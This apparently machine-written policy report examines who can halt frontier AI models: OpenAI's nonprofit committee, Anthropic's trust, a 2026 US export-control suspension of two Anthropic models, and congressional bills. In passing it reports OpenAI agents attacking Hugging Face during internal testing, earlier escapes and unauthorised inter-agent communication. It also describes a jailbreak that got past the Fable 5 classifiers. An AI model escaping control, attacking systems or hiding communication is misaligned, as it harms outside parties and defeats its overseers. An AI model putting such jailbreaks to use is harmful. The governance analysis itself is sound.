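OpenAI's executives made the Astra decisions, but the company's directors answer to a nonprofit foundation, and one of the foundation's committees can halt a release. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given an independent trust the power to choose most of its board. Bodies like these can act without waiting for a legislature, and their members have duties beyond making money for shareholders. Whether they could refuse a profitable model depends on their exact powers and on what happens when they use them.

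### A dismissal that lasted five days

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and it defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. When it later created a for-profit company to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control, and investors had no vote on who ran the company.

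On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he returned five days later. Three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats. One of them, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

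Sutskever was speaking at the 2026 trial of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competitor, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* describes a deposition in which Helen Toner, who also lost her seat as a director, said that the mission was "deeply related" to safety. Piedmont Exedra reported that a former safety employee, a director who had voted for the dismissal and an expert on nonprofits each suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. This was evidence for Musk's side in a dispute between business rivals, but the directors had acted on their doubts long before he sued.

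OpenAI's board was not trying to stop a model when it fired the chief executive in 2023, so the episode is only indirect evidence of what would happen if it did. Employees would probably object less to halting one product than to losing a popular chief executive. Still, the directors had full legal authority, and their decision lasted less than a week because the company could not run without its staff. Many employees also had a financial stake in OpenAI, which would give them a reason to oppose a board that stopped a valuable model.

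### What the 2025 agreements added

OpenAI then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, because both supervise charities. After they intervened, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). But the foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and lets it replace the whole board.

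The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over models. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, up to "halting the release of models or AI systems". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that it can do so "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee can therefore refuse a model that passes every test in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

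The company's directors must also "consider only the Mission" when they decide on safety and security, and may not take the stockholders' financial interests into account. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may attend all the company's board meetings and receives all the safety information that its directors get.

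These terms are clearest about release. They don't specify whether the committee can stop a training run or stop staff from using a model, although the approval right might extend that far. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, notes that OpenAI has never explained publicly what it counts as a safety and security decision. This matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing that involved no release.

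Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors. It must also give notice of any material change to the committee's authority. A San Francisco court would settle disputes about the agreement. The two states therefore protect the committee's powers, but these agreements give them no say in whether a particular model goes ahead.

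### Whether the committee has ever said no

When the agreements were announced, the consumer advocate Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal might count as such evidence, but it failed. A few days after Weissman's remark, Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings, in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*

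According to Not For Private Gain, he testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He also said the company had not resisted. This is the best evidence that a body inside a frontier developer can slow a release, but outsiders don't know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what changed as a result.

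It is also unclear what the committee did in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but has not said whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the head of safety systems, rather than the committee, explained why in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) traced the decision to worries among the company's researchers.

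The committee may also be too weak to use its powers well. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. Kolter is the only member who does not also sit on the company's board, so the other three could outvote Kolter. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who serves only the foundation, but by September it had not named one. It had added two directors to both boards, and each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

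### Anthropic's trust chooses the directors

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single class of shares, Class T. The trustees used these shares to elect a growing number of directors, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. The trust can now elect and remove a majority of the board.

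Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements meant to keep them from having any financial interest in the company. Anthropic picked the first trustees, and trustees now elect their successors. They choose directors and advise the board and the company's leaders.

Unlike OpenAI's committee, the trust has no power over a release. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust also cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and generally has no vote on other shareholder matters. To stop a model against management's wishes, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected. If that failed, they could remove those directors and elect others, who could then vote to stop the model or replace Amodei. This would probably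 take too long to stop a release planned for the following week.

Anthropic's directors also work under a looser duty than OpenAI's. Even on safety questions, they must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. They may therefore lawfully give some weight to the revenue a dangerous model would bring, which OpenAI's directors may not.

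A large enough majority of stockholders can also amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, which the Harvard account calls a failsafe against the trustees. The online essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew attention to this clause and to another that lets some long-standing stockholders enforce the trust agreement, though the essay's author admitted not understanding the second clause.

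### What the share listing changes

Anthropic published its plan to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts five classes of stock, of which the public can buy one. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, leaving public investors with 49.9% however many shares they buy. The trust keeps its majority of board seats, and the founders' votes largely decide who gets the rest.

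This protects the trust from outside investors but not from insiders. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. OpenAI's employees reversed a board decision in 2023 without having a vote. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees would have a formal way to help do the same. He expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left, and describes it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

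Because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee. A separate board committee on safety and risk has two members, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

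### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

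A reasonable argument supports this. If a careful developer stops while an equally advanced and less careful one continues, the dangerous ability arrives anyway, and the careful developer has less influence over how people use it. But a company is also most likely to cut corners in a close race, so the new condition removes the promise when keeping it would do the most good.

The policy still has real procedures, including capability thresholds, risk reports, executive approvals and, in some cases, outside review (Wang, 2026, *Final Authority in AI Governance*). But Anthropic's own leaders make the decisions, and the trust can do little about any single one. Nothing in its published powers would have let the trustees veto the new version, for example. They could only have tried to persuade the board or change its members. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus also makes clear that Anthropic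 will not slow frontier development by itself, although Amodei has called for the whole industry to do so.

### Meta and the White House accord

Meta has neither a controlling nonprofit nor a trust. Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the shareholder votes, so he can elect the directors who are supposed to supervise him. He can stop any model at once, and no one else at the company can force him to stop one. Anthropic is more like Meta than it looks while its founders are there, since they will also hold a majority of general votes. But they don't choose most of the board, and they need to agree among themselves.

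On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that would add some oversight at each company through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as a form of self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). President Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. A board committee on AI would be a real change for Meta, but Zuckerberg's votes would still decide who sat on it. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could release a model even if its auditor objected.

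### Testing the power to say no

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) offer a way to tell whether a power to stop a system is real or only described. They ask who inside an organisation can stop the system, and who outside can check the decision and act if they disagree. An answer must name the person who owns the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, and include a number that someone else can check. It must also identify a stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation, or state that neither has happened.

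The failure of Credit Suisse shows why the last requirement is included. The Swiss regulator had broad authority over the bank and had voiced concerns for years, but it never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Three of the paper's authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the approach, but the test is simple enough for anyone to apply.

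| | Named person | Date | Number | Stop used or tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter, as chair | Powers set out in September 2024 and confirmed in October 2025 | Two formal requests for delay | Used, by Kolter's own account |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Neil "Buddy" Shah, as chair | 2023 | A majority of board seats, but no count of decisions challenged or changed | It has no power to stop a model, and no removal of a director is publicly known |
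| White House accord | Each company's committee and auditor | Signed 29 September 2026 | Depends on what the auditors publish | Nobody can enforce one |

OpenAI's committee does best on the test from Rosenbacke and colleagues, but it doesn't fully pass. They want one person to be responsible for each decision, and Kolter is one of four members. No independent observer watched the delays. They also want companies to publish figures such as the number of delays, but the public knows OpenAI's number only because a competitor sued and Kolter had to testify.

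Anthropic could easily improve its result by stating how often the trustees have challenged a decision and how often the company changed course. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the second figure more informative than a count of stops, since a high count may reflect either a vigilant supervisor or a careless company.

Meta would pass the first part of the test more easily than either of them, because everybody knows who makes the decision. The test shows whether someone can answer for a decision, but not whose interests that person serves.

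None of the three gives an outsider the power to stop a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues found that no laboratory had described anyone outside the company who could stop anything. The outside assessors now working inside OpenAI, and those Anthropic has promised to admit, get access. A bank supervisor also has funding that the bank can't withdraw, and can escalate from warnings to orders and finally to direct action. Without that funding and those powers, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue, an evaluator is an auditor whose report may arrive after the training run.

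### The case for private guardians, and its limits

Regular access to what the company knows gives these bodies an advantage that no government now has. Kolter can sit in on the meeting where a release is discussed and ask for more test data the same day. Wang generally wants businesses that use AI to have the final say over what it does for them, but makes an exception for the most capable models because their developers can see a new danger before anyone else.

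Knowledge inside a company doesn't always reach the people at the top. OpenAI engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised communication in May 2026, but the company didn't understand what it meant until after an audit in July. A part-time committee without staff would have had little chance of noticing sooner.

A duty beyond profit can also help a board refuse a dangerous model. An ordinary director who gave up billions in revenue to protect strangers might have to justify that to shareholders. The OpenAI agreements reverse this on questions of safety, so a director who refused a dangerous model would have legal support. Anthropic similarly warns investors in its prospectus that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

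But the duty is hard to enforce because the people it protects have no vote and mostly can't sue. Delaware's attorney general can act for them against the nonprofit, but would first have to learn of a decision that the committee treats as confidential. The people who owe the duty are also close to the company. Apart from Kolter, every member of the foundation's board in September 2026 was also a director of the business it supervises.

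Investors without votes can still put pressure on a board. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. The company will owe that money whether or not it releases its next model. Trustees who own no shares can ignore the share price, but they still have to consider whether a long pause would leave the company unable to pay.

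### Safeguards or the model itself

On paper, OpenAI's committee could decide whether a model is justified, because its only standard, a mission to benefit all of humanity, is broader than a check on whether the risks are acceptable. In practice, its role is closer to optimization. Under the agreements, a halt is the strongest of its "mitigation measures", and Kolter described delays that last "until certain mitigations are met". A committee that works this way asks what the company must fix before release, and seldom whether people would be better off if the model had never been built. Its explicit power also applies to release, when the money already spent on training makes approval more likely.

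Even a perfectly conscientious board would have trouble deciding on behalf of society, because it controls only one company. Suppose two developers can each build a similar model. If only one does, society suffers a net loss of £100 million. A second model would then bring a net gain of £20 million, because competition would lower prices and criminals would gain little they could not already get from the first. A board that expects its rival to go ahead will conclude that society is better off if it builds too. If both boards reason like this, society ends up £80 million worse off than if neither model had been built. An authority over both companies could prevent this loss by refusing both models.

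Anthropic's new condition for pausing also depends on how close its competitors are. OpenAI's Charter includes a voluntary commitment meant to avoid this competitive pressure. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping. The 2025 agreements require OpenAI to keep publishing the Charter, but Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the commitment still stands and explain how it has prepared to carry it out.

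## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Unlike a company's board, a government can act against any developer's models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to block foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic then switched both models off for every customer. National Law Review calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

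### From launch to return

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a general release of this class of model.

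Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, and the government learned of it. On Friday 12 June officials telephoned Anthropic. The two sides disagree about what happened next. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company says officials asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes and gave no details. A senior administration official says the company did not take the request to fix the problem seriously. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

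Lutnick wrote that, "until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence to provide the models to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and violations carried criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

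The shutdown affected people who had nothing to do with the security concern. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to both models while it was evaluating them. Legion, a Californian company whose product depends on Anthropic's models, sued the US government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so an order that blocked only foreigners would have hurt it too.

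Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 stayed restricted although it had the stronger safeguards, presumably because officials could list the users of Mythos 5 by name. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 was still available only to selected organisations.

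### The power the government used

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and that it does not publish them. Bloomberg published this one on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review.

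The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited the department's regulations, which let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

The law firm Mayer Brown gives reasons to doubt that these powers covered the case. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Between 2009 and 2014 it had also advised three times that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and users of a hosted model get that kind of access. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote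 access, which suggests it may not already have that power. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) nevertheless judged the legal authority plausible but found the facts unclear.

The procedure was as unusual as the legal theory. Four House members, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the department's letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed it.

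### What the government feared and what Anthropic disputed

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no supporting facts. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported, citing one unnamed person, that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls. President Trump's adviser David Sacks publicly described the jailbreak as the cause of the controls and said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it.

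An order about foreigners does not address any of these concerns well. If the problem was the jailbreak, a criminal in Ohio could use it as easily as one abroad, and the order stopped the one in Ohio only because Anthropic could not tell the two apart. A better filter on Fable 5 would not help if the problem was Chinese access to Mythos.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, said the company had seen only spoken evidence of a narrow technique that found a few minor flaws, all already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added on 30 June that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce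 the same demonstration.

These claims come from a company defending its product, and no other testers have published a check of them. Unnamed officials gave Fox Business a very different account, in which Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities through Fable 5. The officials have not published their evidence either.

Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's assessment is public only through Anthropic's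 post. It is also hard to reconcile with the order, because if the old safeguards were already that strong, it is unclear why a single jailbreak justified withdrawing the model.

According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

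### A quick response or an arbitrary one

Supporters of the order can point out that the government acted within days of the launch, and that the developer had called this class of model too dangerous for general release. A working attack tool spreads quickly, and a public rule-making process would have taken months. Publishing the details of a jailbreak would have helped people copy it. The suspension was short and ended with a stronger filter. Sacks said the administration had acted reluctantly and that the problem should be easy to solve.

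Critics object that nobody outside the government knew what standard Anthropic had failed to meet. Anthropic had tested the safeguards with the government before the launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release. Dozens of cybersecurity executives and researchers asked Lutnick to lift the controls. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported that they disagreed about whether to regulate AI but agreed that any controls should come from scientific evaluation and democratic rule-making.

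The earlier conflict between Anthropic and the government makes the lack of published reasons more serious. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that could have allowed their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued in March, alleging retaliation for its views (OPB, *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label*, 2026). Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the June order. He may be right, but outsiders can't check because the government did not publish a comparison of Fable 5 with its rivals.

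The need for speed justifies the first few days of the suspension better than the rest. By the second week, officials had had time to write down their evidence. The need to keep the jailbreak secret doesn't explain their silence either, since the four House members had offered to hear the details in a classified session.

The June executive order had set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, and Fox Business' sources said officials had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the scheme's first test case. In July, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not go through the scheme. A developer that hears this will treat the voluntary scheme as something close to a permit. Lutnick similarly said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5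 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

### The government took over a question about safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 already existed when the government stepped in. The order did not require Anthropic to delete them or stop developing successors, and its US employees could lawfully have kept using them. The conditions for lifting the order concerned filters, monitoring and cooperation. In radiation protection terms, the government had intervened in optimization, which is normally left to the operator under the regulator's rules.

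The new classifier involves a trade-off between stopping jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. Suppose Fable 5 receives a million programming requests a day, of which 100 use the jailbreak, and the classifier stops 99 of them. If it also blocks an extra 0.5% of the harmless requests, about 5,000 customers a day get an answer from a weaker model. That is about 50 customers for each jailbreak stopped, so the classifier is worth having only if a successful jailbreak does more than about 50 times as much harm as one weaker answer.

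Anthropic and the government disagreed about the size of that harm. If a successful jailbreak opens Mythos's full abilities, the filter is worth the benefits lost, but if other public models can do the same thing, a jailbreak adds almost no danger and the filter isn't worth it. While the government was keeping its product off the market, Anthropic chose a stricter filter. Neither side published an estimate of the benefits lost.

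Anthropic had decided on its own to train a model with these abilities, and no US law required it to ask the government first.

However, Anthropic believes that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it warned that applying the government's apparent standard to everyone would stop all new frontier releases. If the company is right, an official who required perfect safeguards would in effect ban those releases without asking whether the models do more good than harm.

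### What a lawful halt power needs

Even Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a transparent and fair process. The four House members' questions to the department cover most of what such a statute would have to settle.

| | June 2026 | What a statute could require |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A risk of foreign military use, named in a private letter | Published criteria for how serious a danger must be |
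| Evidence | Spoken, by Anthropic's account | Written findings for the developer, with secret parts for a judge |
| Deadline | None; the order ran until the department changed it | Automatic expiry unless the authority proves its case |
| Appeal | No hearing before the shutdown | A hearing within days, before someone outside the department |
| Protection against political use | A cabinet member decided | An independent decision-maker and the same tests for rival models |

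Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill they demand and how easily others can find them. Lawmakers could start from these criteria but should not leave the scoring to the companies. The comparison with existing tools is also a weakness, because if each new model only has to be no more dangerous than those already on sale, the permitted level of danger can rise with every release.

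No list written in advance will cover every threat, so a statute could let an official halt a model immediately on weaker evidence, but only for a short time. With a 14-day limit, the June order would have expired on 26 June unless the department had convinced a judge that the jailbreak was serious. Anthropic would have lost two weeks of sales even if the official was wrong, and the government would have had to let a dangerous model return if the department could not make its case in time. A longer limit would shift more of the harm from errors onto the developer and its customers.

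An appeal has to be decided before the halt does much harm. Legion sued eleven days after the shutdown, and the department lifted the controls a week later, which left the court with little to stop. Anthropic did not join the suit. It was negotiating with the officials whose order Legion was challenging, and had reason not to antagonise them. An automatic hearing would protect developers that are afraid to ask for one.

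Protection against political use is the hardest requirement to write into law. Kessler said that CAISI carries out the government's risk assessments, but CAISI belongs to the department whose secretary signed the order. The UK separates the Justifying Authority from a practice's promoters. A US version of that rule would also have to keep the decision away from officials in a dispute with the developer, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic. Testing rival models the same way would also help, because a court could then see whether the authority had let a competitor's equally dangerous model stay on sale.

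## Bills in the US Congress: permits, halts and court orders

No US statute sets out when officials may stop a frontier model because it is dangerous, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department relied on export controls. Members of Congress have since proposed a permit system and a power to halt deployment, and an older bill would create a compulsory testing programme. Anthropic has written its own draft legislation, under which only a federal judge could stop a model.

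### Permission to train or permission to release

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of the sponsors' announcement. Three weeks earlier, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar had proposed a wider ban that also covered systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks.

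The bill would also pause work on systems that fall short of superintelligence if they are trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The EU uses almost the same threshold, but developers that exceed it there can continue training.

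News reports differ on what happens after the pause. The Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, published in the Los Angeles Times, mentions federal approval only for deployment. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a permit required for any work on advanced AI.

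According to Stan, a company needs a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies must "submit pre-development plans to the department and get final approval before public deployment". A company therefore needs a charter before it can train anything above the threshold, and a separate approval for each model before release.

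Between the two, the company files a plan for the model. Filing a plan is a weaker requirement than waiting for consent, so a chartered company could probably start a training run that officials disliked, though they would know about it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) explains that the department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. Because the department would write the detailed rules, it might later require companies to wait for its consent before each run.

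Company decision-makers who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could seize intellectual property connected with the violation. Wilkins also mentions ten-year bans on working in the industry. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces it to dissolve.

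The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the bill as a way to hold developers to their own promises. It quotes pledges by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop or delay work if their models outgrew their safeguards. The bill goes well beyond those pledges, though. The companies promised to stop when a particular model proved too dangerous, whereas the pause would apply to every model above the threshold, including ones that nobody considers dangerous. (Sanders also has a separate bill, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards.)

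### A test without a pass mark

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for advanced AI. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a system's code, training data and weights. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to CongressDocket, a website that summarises legislation.

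A developer that refused to take part could not deploy its system and would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day. Officials would try to break the safeguards of each participating system with methods at least as strong as those of real attackers, then send the developer a formal report on the risks. The programme has no pass mark, so a developer that had cooperated could release its system the day after receiving the report, whatever its findings.

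The bill also defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so it would not stop a company's staff from using an untested system. The duty to take part begins before deployment, because the bill counts anyone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer.

Hawley's bill goes further in applying the idea that governments should learn before they regulate. It would let Energy Department staff examine the weights themselves, whereas EU officials depend heavily on what companies tell them. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including licensing requirements. The bill's programme would also have to prepare options for the government, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

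### An official's halt and a judge's halt

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. It is part of a wider plan released in June as a discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Like the three state laws, the FRONTIER Act relies mainly on published safety frameworks. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), its threshold is more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which officials could adjust by rule.

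Large developers would have to report safety incidents and follow their own frameworks, which must explain how they decide on deployment. The very largest would also have to hire outside verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department, to continually check how they manage risks. The main addition to the state laws is that, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government could stop the deployment of dangerous models.

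Anthropic confirmed in the autumn that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. The draft has similar duties but a much narrower halt power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if a catastrophe was foreseeable in the near term, defined as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The cause would also have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, D.C.

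Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to tell the department about any such imminent risk. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The News International says Democrats have resisted such overrides in other proposals.

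The draft would bar the method the government used against Anthropic in June. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, and a letter from its secretary would no longer be enough. Anthropic therefore has an obvious interest in these terms, though any developer would benefit equally.

The News International reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Thune is the Republican majority leader and Klobuchar is a Democrat, so the bill could attract votes from both parties.

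The table compares the four proposals that set specific terms for frontier models. The Great American AI Act draft has no separate column because its sponsors moved their plan for these models into the FRONTIER Act.

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The developer, after federal testing | The developer, unless the government halts deployment | The developer, unless a federal judge halts the model |
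| What it covers | Systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more | Systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> | Models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> | Very large models from companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research |
| Stage | Before development and before release | Testing duties from the start of training; possible bar on release | Deployment | Release and use |
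| Standard | No superintelligence; safety rules that the department will write | Taking part in the programme | The model is dangerous | Near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from three causes |
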